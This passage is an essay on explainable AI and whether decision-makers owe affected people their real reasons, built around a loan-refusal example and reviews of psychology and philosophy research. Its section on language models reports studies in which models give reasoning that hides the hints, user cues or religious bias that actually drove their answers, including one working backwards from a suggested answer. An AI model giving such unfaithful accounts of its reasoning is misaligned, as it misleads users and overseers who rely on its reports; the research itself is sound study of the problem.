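Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, take a position between the two. They want systems to provide "reason explanations", which report the system's motivating reasons, meaning the information that actually led to a recommendation and what each piece counted for. A person can then check whether these were good reasons by comparing them with the normative ones.

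Software has no motives in the ordinary sense, so they define motivating reasons by function. A piece of information is a system's reason for an output if it plays the right role in determining the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. By this definition, Ada's short stay can be one of the formula's reasons for her low score.

Baum and colleagues use the example of April, the job applicant from the work of Speith and colleagues, and Herbert, the manager who makes the final decision. Herbert puts April among his top three candidates because of her grades, her experience and her foreign language. The system leaves her out. It may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. If Herbert can't tell which, he has no good basis for either following the system or overruling it. They accept that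 track records sometimes help, but it is hard to measure how often anyone has picked the best applicant.

If Herbert knows the system's reasons, he can work out where his judgment differs from the system's. They may differ on a fact, such as how much experience April has, or on how a fact should affect the decision. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The system might treat the bribe as a sign of poor character, or it might give her degree no weight without otherwise counting the bribe against her. A counterfactual explanation, that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, is consistent with both. Herbert needs to know which role the bribe played because he may agree with one and reject the other.

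This account explains well why real reasons are useful even to someone who mainly cares about justification, but its method for obtaining them is weak. Baum and colleagues say that a reason explanation must not be a confabulation, an invented account that its author believes. But for opaque models, they suggest building a simpler system that behaves similarly for similar applicants and taking the reasons from that system. The surrogate that reproduced every score in the lender's records without using debt would meet this standard on past applicants, yet the reasons taken from it would be wrong.

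### How well people know their own reasons

A rule that people must state their real reasons is useful only if they know those reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

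In another study, students memorized pairs of words and then did small tasks such as naming a detergent. The researchers had chosen some pairs to prompt a particular answer, such as "ocean–moon" for Tide. Across eight such prompts, the average share of students who gave the intended answer rose from 10% to 20%. Students who were asked why they had named Tide tended to say that it was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

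Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an outsider would. A study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows supports this. Participants judged a job applicant whose file varied in details such as her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. Their accounts of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of people who had only heard about the details, but for most of the judgments, neither matched the real influences. The exception was her intelligence. Participants accurately reported what had influenced that judgment, probably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence.

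Critics have questioned how much the stocking study shows. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggest that shoppers looked from left to right and, when they found no difference, preferred the last pair they had examined. Position would then have affected only the order in which they looked, and a shopper who praised the fabric might have been truthfully reporting what she thought when she chose. In the word-pair study, if 10% of students would have given the intended answer without learning the pairs, about half of those who gave it after learning them may have reported their real reason. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report much more accurately on what they are attending to during a task than on why they did something earlier.

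Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more dramatic effect in 2005, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the count included those who said later that they had suspected something. The rest usually explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

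This also happens with opinions that matter more to people. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 people rate statements on moral questions, then secretly reversed the wording of two of the statements. When the participants were asked to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. They don't show how often people do so when nobody has swapped the photographs. Some participants may also have noticed the swap but been too polite to object. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) found that participants detected 80% of the swaps when an interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen, compared with 33% without this help.

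Babic and colleagues argue that we should ask only whether a decision is justifiable, because people have poor access to their own motives. That is a good reason not to rely on a loan officer's memory. But the researchers didn't have to ask the shoppers whether position influenced them, because they could tell by counting choices. A lender can study its own officers in the same way, and it doesn't even need an experiment for a formula like Ada's.

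### Language models' accounts of their own answers

Large language models can write out reasons for their answers, including step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) before the answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by changing something in the question and checking whether the answer changes even though the change doesn't appear in the reasoning.

Miles Turpin and colleagues popularized the test in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. This made the models choose A more often on new questions and reduced their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations for answers that followed the pattern, only one mentioned it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran a similar test on newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint in the question changed the answer,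 Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another Anthropic team, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the total was about 92, another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the explanation may differ from the computation because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

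The model's account of carrying the 1 is false as an explanation of how it reached 95, but it is still a good justification, because carrying the 1 proves that the answer is correct whatever happened inside the network. The account is much less useful to someone who wants to know which other sums the model might get wrong.

An unfaithful account can also be a bad argument. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, so it had worked backwards from the suggestion. When the researchers suggested other answers, the reasoning changed to match. The written steps looked like a calculation but gave no independent support for the answer.

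Lindsey and colleagues checked their account by suppressing parts of the network and observing the effect on its output. But they studied a simplified replacement for the model, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the questions they tried.

More recent studies still find large gaps between the reasoning models state and what influenced their answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of the user's views. When an answer matched those views, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor it. Every model disclosed this less often when the signs came from a tool, such as one that retrieved emails, than when they came in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage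 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably eliminate this difference. The overall disclosure rates are less certain, because a second model that judged the same transcripts found more disclosure for every model tested.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the study closest to Ada's case, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on up to 2,500 invented applications, and altered one characteristic of the applicant at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. When changing the religion reversed the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed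 by good credit in the other.

Five of the seven models also favoured women by about 2 or 3 percentage points, usually without citing gender. The alterations may have changed more than the researchers intended, although they discarded 42% of the characteristics they had planned to test to avoid this problem. A justification can also mention a characteristic without identifying it as an influence on the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more than the other models, but in loan cases it described them as irrelevant, which the researchers' filter could count as disclosure.

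Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested something else: whether a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its answers to similar questions. Another model made the predictions, with and without the explanation. The researchers then calculated what share of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

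A model's explanations of its answers can help other models predict its next answer. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and employees leaving their jobs, these explanations reduced wrong predictions by between 11% and 37%. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, is a 25% reduction. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, which suggests that they contain some real information about how it decides. But between 5% and 15% of the models' own explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong.

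These results are compatible with the others. An explanation may usually identify the main factors but omit a small, important influence, such as religion. It may also predict well without being faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so one changed answer doesn't prove that a hint caused the change. This is a fair criticism of tests that use one run per question, but chance alone wouldn't consistently favour applicants of one religion across thousands of applications.

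### A right decision reached through a bad proxy

Suppose years at an address predict nothing about repayment. Ada would have scored 24 before her move, so a worthless proxy made the difference between approval and refusal. But the lender then reviews her case and finds another loan of 20,000 euros that she forgot to list. Her debt is really 30,000 euros, and her income and debt together give her 20 − 24 = −4 points. Even under the old rule, she would need twelve years at her address to reach 20.

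This case favours the view that a justification need not state the reasons that produced the decision. The undisclosed debt justifies refusing her, although it played no part in the original refusal. Requiring the original reasons would only make the lender cancel its decision and make the same one again, as the Commission did after *Chenery*. The lender still can't claim that it judged her application well, because it reached a justified decision by luck. It also has to stop using the proxy, since other applicants won't have an undisclosed debt that justifies refusing them.

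### A rule applied again to new people

Suppose instead that Ada's details are correct, and the lender defends refusing her by saying that nobody who already owes over a fifth of their income should borrow more. Ada owes a quarter of hers, so the principle supports the decision, and it may well be sensible, but it isn't the lender's rule.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years | Stated principle | Actual rule |
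|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40 | 10 | 2 | Refuse | Refuse (16) |
| Her brother | 50 | 10 | 1 | Approve | Refuse (19) |
| Someone with a longer stay | 40 | 10 | 6 | Refuse | Approve (24) |

The principle justifies the right result for Ada but the wrong one for the next two applicants. Mayne and colleagues found the same failure in GPT-5.2. In an imagined traffic accident, it chose to drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

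A system that will make thousands more decisions needs a justification that fits the rule it actually uses, so this case supports answering "yes". Babic and colleagues come close to accepting this. When they extend their flu example, the hospital responds to the racial imbalance by choosing the poorest patients instead of the sickest. Babic and colleagues think the hospital should at least disclose the switch and the reason for it, even if the final group of patients is balanced.

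The justification has to match the rule, not the motives of whoever chose it. If a director bought the scoring software because a cousin sells it, that is a reason to look at the software more carefully, but it doesn't change who gets a loan.

### A forbidden cause and a good excuse

Suppose a loan officer refuses Ada because of her religion, and only later notices that she scored 16. The score is a true and relevant ground for refusal. But if the officer approves other people who score 16, the lender isn't applying that ground, and citing it to Ada is a pretext. If the lender refuses everyone who scores 16, it would have refused Ada anyway.

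This case favours "yes" in both versions if the question is whether the officer wronged her. It is less clear that she should now get the loan. As in *McKennon*, the later reason can affect the remedy without excusing the discrimination, and a lender that refuses everyone else with her score has a good argument for refusing her too.

Ada would find it very hard to discover any of this from her own refusal. A letter citing her debt and income would look the same whether or not religion had influenced the decision, and religion did influence decisions on the loan applications that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. In 10,000 pairs of applications identical except for religion, a difference of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about 370 approvals, but no single pair would prove it. To show that religion played no part in its decisions, a lender therefore has to compare how its officers or language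 models treat applicants who differ only in religion, because their stated reasons aren't enough.

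## Experiments on what explanations and justifications do to people

Suppose the lender writes to Ada about refusing her a loan and wants to know whether the letter worked. It could ask whether she understands the decision, give her another applicant's details and see whether she can predict the result, ask whether she thinks the refusal was fair, or wait to see whether she complains. These measures can disagree. After reading the letter, Ada may feel well informed but still be unable to predict another applicant's result, or she may learn the formula and decide that it is unfair. Researchers have measured all four outcomes, but rarely in the same experiment.

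### Feeling that one understands

People tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

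Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 people. Its cause is less clear. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people who rate how well they know how a device works may be answering the easier question of whether they know how to use it. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves work. Similarly, an applicant who says she understands credit scores may only mean that she knows what lenders do with them.

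After people try to explain a device such as a zipper, they rate their understanding of it lower. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that this is at most partly because the attempt shows them what they don't know about the device. In one of their experiments, 156 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one of them and then rated all six again. Another 172 people copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell by 0.36 for the device people had explained, by 0.44 for the five they hadn't, and by 0.19 among the people who copied text.

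People who struggle to explain a zipper also become less sure that they understand helicopters, and some of this drop in confidence occurs even when people explain nothing. In a further experiment that covered snow, earthquakes and economic policy as well as devices, the three drops in ratings were 0.21, 0.42 and 0.15. A study that only compares ratings before and after people explain something will therefore exaggerate how much they have learned about a particular gap in their knowledge.

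### Predicting what a credit model will do

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people using explanations of a loan model. The model predicted an applicant's risk of default from seven facts. It was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees, so nobody could follow the whole calculation. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 applications with a predicted risk for each.

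A feature attribution started from the average default rate of 32% and showed how much each of the applicant's details raised or lowered the prediction. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Red shading marked details that raised the risk and blue marked those that lowered it. Participants could load more applications, or invent an applicant and see how changing the details affected the prediction.

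Forty people from a university mailing list did the study with a moderator present, and 107 online workers did it alone. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points:

| When they rated themselves | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
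| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In six of the test questions, participants chose which of five ranges the model's prediction would fall into. In the other two, they chose which of three applicants the model would rate as the highest or lowest risk. Someone who guessed would get about 1.87 right on average (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The moderated group got 2.85 right and the online group 2.66, which is about 16% and 13% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Both groups had learned a little more than these percentages indicate, because their wrong answers were closer to the truth than guesses would have been.

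The online workers' ratings hardly changed until they saw their results, then fell below their level before any explanation. The moderated group lowered theirs earlier, when they had to write down how the model worked, and spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with less than 7 for the online workers. A lender that only asked applicants whether they understood would get an answer more like the online workers' early ratings.

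Chromik and colleagues had no group that rated itself repeatedly without taking the test, so some of the fall in ratings may have happened without it. But the total falls, 0.87 and 1.11 points, were several times larger than those among the people who copied text in Meyers and colleagues' study. A more serious problem is that nobody took the prediction test before seeing the explanations. The explanations raised the online workers' ratings from 4.33 to 4.75, but we don't know whether they improved anyone's predictions.

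The result also depends on the model. With Ada's formula, anyone comfortable with arithmetic could get all eight questions right. In a random forest, the effect of one detail can depend on the others, so its share may differ from one case to the next. Six participants who thought aloud noticed this but found it hard to tell when they could generalise. Some remembered a rule, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another detail, such as gender, also mattered.

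Explaining something can lower people's confidence, but it can also help them learn. Lombrozo (2017), in *Learning By Thinking*, describes a study in which an adult went through a storybook with young children, stopping at certain points to ask half of them why something had happened and the other half yes-or-no questions about the same events. Nobody told the children whether their explanations were right, but those who had explained were much more likely than the others to find a general lesson, such as that patience is a virtue, instead of one about the particular characters.

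Ada might therefore learn more by explaining to her sister why she was refused than by reading a second letter. But Lombrozo also asks when explaining only strengthens a mistaken belief, so Ada would need a way to check her explanation, such as predicting a few scores and comparing them with the real ones. In Chromik and colleagues' study, 85% of the moderated group and 69% of the online workers agreed that these steps had helped them judge their own understanding.

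### Reasons with nothing in them

If people can feel that they understand without understanding much, an explanation that contains no information might satisfy them. The usual evidence is an experiment at a university copying machine in New York, which Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) report in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine, and the rest heard "because I'm in a rush". The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

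| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason made no difference for large favours, though popular accounts of the experiment often treat "because" as a magic word. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request when little is at stake, and consider its content when agreeing would inconvenience them. Being refused a loan is more like the large favour, so even if we accept the results, an empty reason shouldn't do much to pacify Ada.

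The samples are also too small to support strong conclusions. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the 33-point advantage of the empty reason for small favours has a standard error of 14 points. (A standard error is roughly how far a result would typically vary by chance if someone repeated the study.) Over both sizes of favour, the advantage is 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. The advantage is 33 points larger for small favours than for large ones, but that difference is uncertain too, with a standard error of 19. One of the two experimenters knew what the researchers hoped to find.

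Later studies have had mixed results. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, also sent experimenters to copying machines. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", which suggests that they were listening to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, didn't reproduce the original result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

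In *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018) wrote that they knew of only one published study that had closely repeated the original. That study found a large advantage for empty reasons, about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but its researchers excluded 34 of their 163 participants. Two looser repetitions found smaller effects. Heino and colleagues also ran their own test with 280 Finnish vocational students who had agreed to get text reminders to wear an activity monitor. Half of the students were also given a reason, for example that the study wouldn't succeed without their help. Those students wore the monitor for a median of 4,808 minutes, compared with 4,909 for the others. All the students had already agreed to take part, though, so a reason may have had little chance to change their behavior.

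*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations of an algorithm's recommendations. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imagined mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, and another ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten learned that the app used the mother's details to work out how many calories and nutrients she needed, and saw how certain each recommendation was.

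| Out of ten people | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood how the app processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

On a five-point scale, median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without an explanation, 4 with an empty one and 5 with a real one. Real explanations may therefore have increased trust somewhat more than empty ones did, but with groups of ten, two or three different participants could have changed the result.

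The empty explanations also had some content. They included the claim that the recommended meal would work best because an algorithm had calculated it. That reason is worthless, but the four people who chose the salad may have been responding to the promise of a better result, since they said they wanted the best result for the mother.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers include a group that gets empty explanations, much as drug trials include a placebo. This is good advice because people who trust a system more after a real explanation than after none may have been persuaded by the content, or may just like getting an explanation.

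But false explanations don't always increase compliance. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with help from an AI, whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Some people also saw plausible explanations that didn't reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation, and participants generally preferred their own intuitions. Perhaps an explanation gives people something specific to disagree with, especially on a subject where they trust their own taste.

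How sensible an explanation looks can also distort people's estimates of a system's accuracy. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people a system that classified images and explained its choices. When the explanations made little sense to a human, participants underestimated the system's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had seen. A lender whose model makes good predictions from odd-looking details could therefore win more trust by describing the model less faithfully.

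### What auditors accepted

Swartout had argued that a record of a program's steps can't show an expert why the steps are reasonable. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995), Ye and Johnson tested whether experts care about the difference. Twenty practising auditors evaluated conclusions from a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered traces of the steps behind a conclusion, justifications that gave reasons for those steps, and accounts of its overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

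This is some of the most direct evidence that justifications persuade people better than traces do. But twenty auditors is a small sample, and their position differs from Ada's. An auditor has to decide whether to rely on the advice and may have to defend that decision to a client, so a reason she can repeat is especially useful. Ada has no such decision to make about the lender's score, and she is worse off if a weak argument convinces her.

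The larger difficulty is that accepting advice is good only when the advice is right. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. An auditor who accepts every answer will also get 80 right. Another auditor sees explanations that help her spot mistakes, and she accepts 72 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. She accepts only 76 answers but gets 88 questions right, because rejecting the other 16 wrong answers leaves her with the correct ones. In a study that measured only acceptance, the second auditor's explanations would look worse.

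Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Lending to people near a cutoff is arguably such a field, because lenders rarely learn how refused applicants would have done. But acceptance is least informative in these fields, because when the advice can't be checked, nobody can tell whether a persuasive justification led to a good decision or a bad one.

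### Fairness and the wish to appeal

Studies of perceived fairness come closer to Ada's situation, because they ask people to put themselves in the position of the person affected. In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues described automated decisions to people, such as refused loans and insurance quotes, and varied the style of explanation. One style, for example, listed how much each input had counted, and another compared the person with a similar past case. The style affected people's judgments of fairness mainly when they saw several styles. When they saw only one, their judgments depended much more on which decision it was than on the style. Binns and colleagues concluded that there may be no single best way to explain such decisions.

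A real applicant gets one letter, so the second result is more relevant to her than the first. It also suggests caution about studies in which participants see two explanations side by side and judge which is better.

In a much larger study, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked (a process explanation), some how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and some got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* announced the results on 10 November 2026.

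On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 after a process explanation and 4.33 after an outcome explanation. These differences are substantial, but people who got an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing, and the kind of explanation mattered very little.

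The researchers attribute the increase in trust to a feeling that the process was fair, and especially to a feeling of respect, which they calculate accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. If that is right, people valued the explanation partly as a courtesy. A polite letter with no real content might then have had some of the same effect. The three groups in the announcement don't include one that got an empty explanation, so we can't tell how much of the change came from what people had learned. (The percentages also need some caution, because people who trust a court for other reasons may also say that it treated them with respect.)

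The researchers present the lower intention to appeal as a benefit because it suggests that people see such rulings as more legitimate. It is a benefit if people give up appeals they would have lost. But if the AI confused a defendant with someone of the same name, the court should want the defendant to appeal. The averages combine everyone in a group, so we can't tell from them whether explanations discouraged hopeless appeals or good ones.

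The people in this study also only imagined a ruling, and risked nothing by saying they would appeal. Someone who has actually lost a case has to find and pay a lawyer, but may also care far more about the result. It is hard to say whether these differences would raise or lower the numbers.

### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can write a fluent paragraph about any decision, which makes it more important to know what people are judging when they rate an explanation. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, studied this with a system that detects fake product reviews. They first interviewed ten people about how they recognise a fake. The interviewees looked for details of a real experience, a coherent story and plausible emotions, among other things. The researchers then instructed ChatGPT 5.0 to classify reviews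 and explain each verdict in those terms, for example by pointing to inconsistent language.

Next, they showed 166 online shoppers six reviews, each with two explanations side by side. One was the paragraph ChatGPT had written. The other, a kind of feature attribution, highlighted the words that had most influenced a different, specialised classifier. Participants preferred the written paragraphs on several measures, including how easy they were to understand, how much they increased trust and how persuasive they were.

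Participants rated some statements about the system, such as whether an explanation made "the AI's decision-making process more transparent", and others about the review, such as whether an explanation had convinced them that the review was or wasn't fake. In the terms used for Ada's questions, the first kind concerns an explanation and the second an epistemic justification. The understandability score included the transparency statement and two statements about how clear and easy the text was. A well-written argument that a review was fake could therefore have received a high score without revealing anything about how the system had classified the review.

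This is a real possibility here, because the researchers designed the paragraphs to follow the way shoppers think, not to reproduce the system's internal logic. They say so, and argue that an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help people make sense of a verdict. That is reasonable if the aim is to help a shopper judge a review, because she can read the review, see whether its language is inconsistent and ignore the system. Ada can't check a lender's claim about her in the same way, because the evidence is in other people's repayment records.

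The paragraphs and the highlighted words also came from different systems, so participants weren't comparing two explanations of the same calculation. ChatGPT had classified all of the reviews correctly, so the study couldn't show whether people would have resisted an equally fluent argument for a wrong verdict. Given Binns and colleagues' result, we should expect a smaller difference if each shopper saw only one kind of explanation.

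### Separating understanding from acceptance

A better experiment would include refusals that people ought to challenge, and check whether they challenge only those. Suppose researchers base one on Ada's lender. They recruit 1,200 people and give each of them an account containing 5 euros and an applicant's papers, including a lease. The lender refuses every application. Half of the refusals are correct. A quarter result from an error in the file, such as listing two years at an address instead of the four on the lease. The last quarter are due to a recent move, although in the lender's own records people who have just moved repay as reliably as everyone else.

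An appeal costs 5 euros and pays 10 if the refusal was wrong. Half of the refusals are wrong, so people who can't tell the wrong ones from the right ones break even on average by appealing. People therefore have a reason to work out whether their own refusal was wrong, and they have to pay to appeal out of mere annoyance.

Each person gets one of four letters. The first contains only the refusal. The second adds a polite but empty reason, such as that the application didn't meet the criteria. The third gives the formula and the figures in the file. The fourth gives a justification with the lender's aims and the default rates for people who have and haven't moved recently, but without the person's own figures. Everyone then rates how well they understand the decision and how fair it was, predicts the results for ten other applicants and decides whether to appeal.

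These are invented results, to show how the outcomes could come apart:

| Letter | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Right predictions out of 10 | Appeals: correct refusal | Appeals: error in file | Appeals: unfounded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 3 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Empty reason | 5 | 5 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Formula and figures | 5 | 9 | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Justification | 5 | 5 | 30% | 30% | 70% |

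People feel they understand equally well with each of the last three letters, but only the formula helps them predict other results. It also helps them find errors in their files, because they can compare the lender's figures with the lease. The justification doesn't help them find errors, but it does help them notice that the rule about recent moves has no basis. The empty reason discourages good and bad appeals equally.

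Each letter goes to 300 people, of whom 150 were correctly refused, 75 have an error in their file and 75 were refused under the unfounded rule. Even between two groups of 75, the difference in appeal rates would have a standard error of at most about 8 percentage points. With groups of ten, like those in the nutrition study, it could be as high as 22 points. A fifth group could get both the formula and the justification, which would test Kolarova and Schmude's view that people need both.

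Suppose the researchers had recorded only how many people appealed. They would have found that 50% appealed after a bare refusal, 35% after the empty reason, 50% after the formula and 40% after the justification. If they had counted fewer appeals as a success, they would have recommended the empty reason.

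## Are affected people owed an explanation, a justification or neither?

Experiments can show how a letter affects Ada, but not whether the lender has a duty to send her one. Some philosophers argue that she has a right to an explanation, while others argue that institutions owe their reasons mainly to the public. Sceptics deny any general right to an explanation, arguing either that explanations rarely matter or that the reasons people want don't exist.

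### Speaking up for oneself

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's general test for rights. Because a right restricts what decision-makers may do, it has to protect an important and widespread interest against a real threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

Vredenburgh calls the interest in this case informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence rules, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Ada could try to influence the rules by telling a regulator that counting years at an address penalises people who move for work. She could plan by paying off some debt before applying again, and hold the lender to account by proving that it had the wrong date for her move.

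Vredenburgh thinks people's interest in being able to speak up for themselves is weighty when an institution has power over them and they can't realistically avoid it. Most people can't buy a home without a lender, for example, whereas members who dislike a chess club's rules can leave. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. never learns the charge against him, so he can't defend himself or work out how he could have obeyed the law. Vredenburgh concludes that such institutions can't be fair or legitimate unless people have the information they need to speak up for themselves.

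To influence a rule or contest its use, people need a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need a causal explanation, which gives the rule and describes what generally causes the outcome the lender cares about. From that description, Ada might learn, for example, that borrowers with some savings default less often because they can absorb an unexpected bill. It does not explain how the system produced her score. Vredenburgh prefers this kind of information partly because it encourages people to become better borrowers rather than just collect points.

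But it helps people get loans only if the lender's rule rewards what causes repayment. If recent movers default because their bills go astray, Ada could reduce her risk of default by forwarding her mail, but this wouldn't raise her score. Since she would also know the rule, she could see this and would have a good objection to the rule.

Someone could object that people need evidence of wrongdoing, not explanations. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs in the US and got none. Every application involved a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Nobody explained the rejections, but his father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint with a federal agency.

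Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't have known that they could challenge the test. Similarly, an applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer used the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that the proxy is doubtful. This is a good argument for giving people reasons. But Behm's case shows the value of a lawyer at least as clearly as the value of an explanation, because his father, a lawyer, challenged the test without an explanation.

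Personal explanations are useful but expensive, and the cheaper alternative of a short, general explanation may not help anyone. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers provide a general description of their rules and reasons, along with free experts who help people apply it to their own cases, as caseworkers in welfare offices do. When Indiana tried automating welfare decisions, people got notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate" and could no longer phone a caseworker to find out which signature was missing.

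Such experts need not be expensive. If a lender refuses 100,000 people a year, and one in twenty asks for an hour of help that costs 40 euros, the total is 200,000 euros, or 2 euros per refusal. An adviser who sees many refusals can also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

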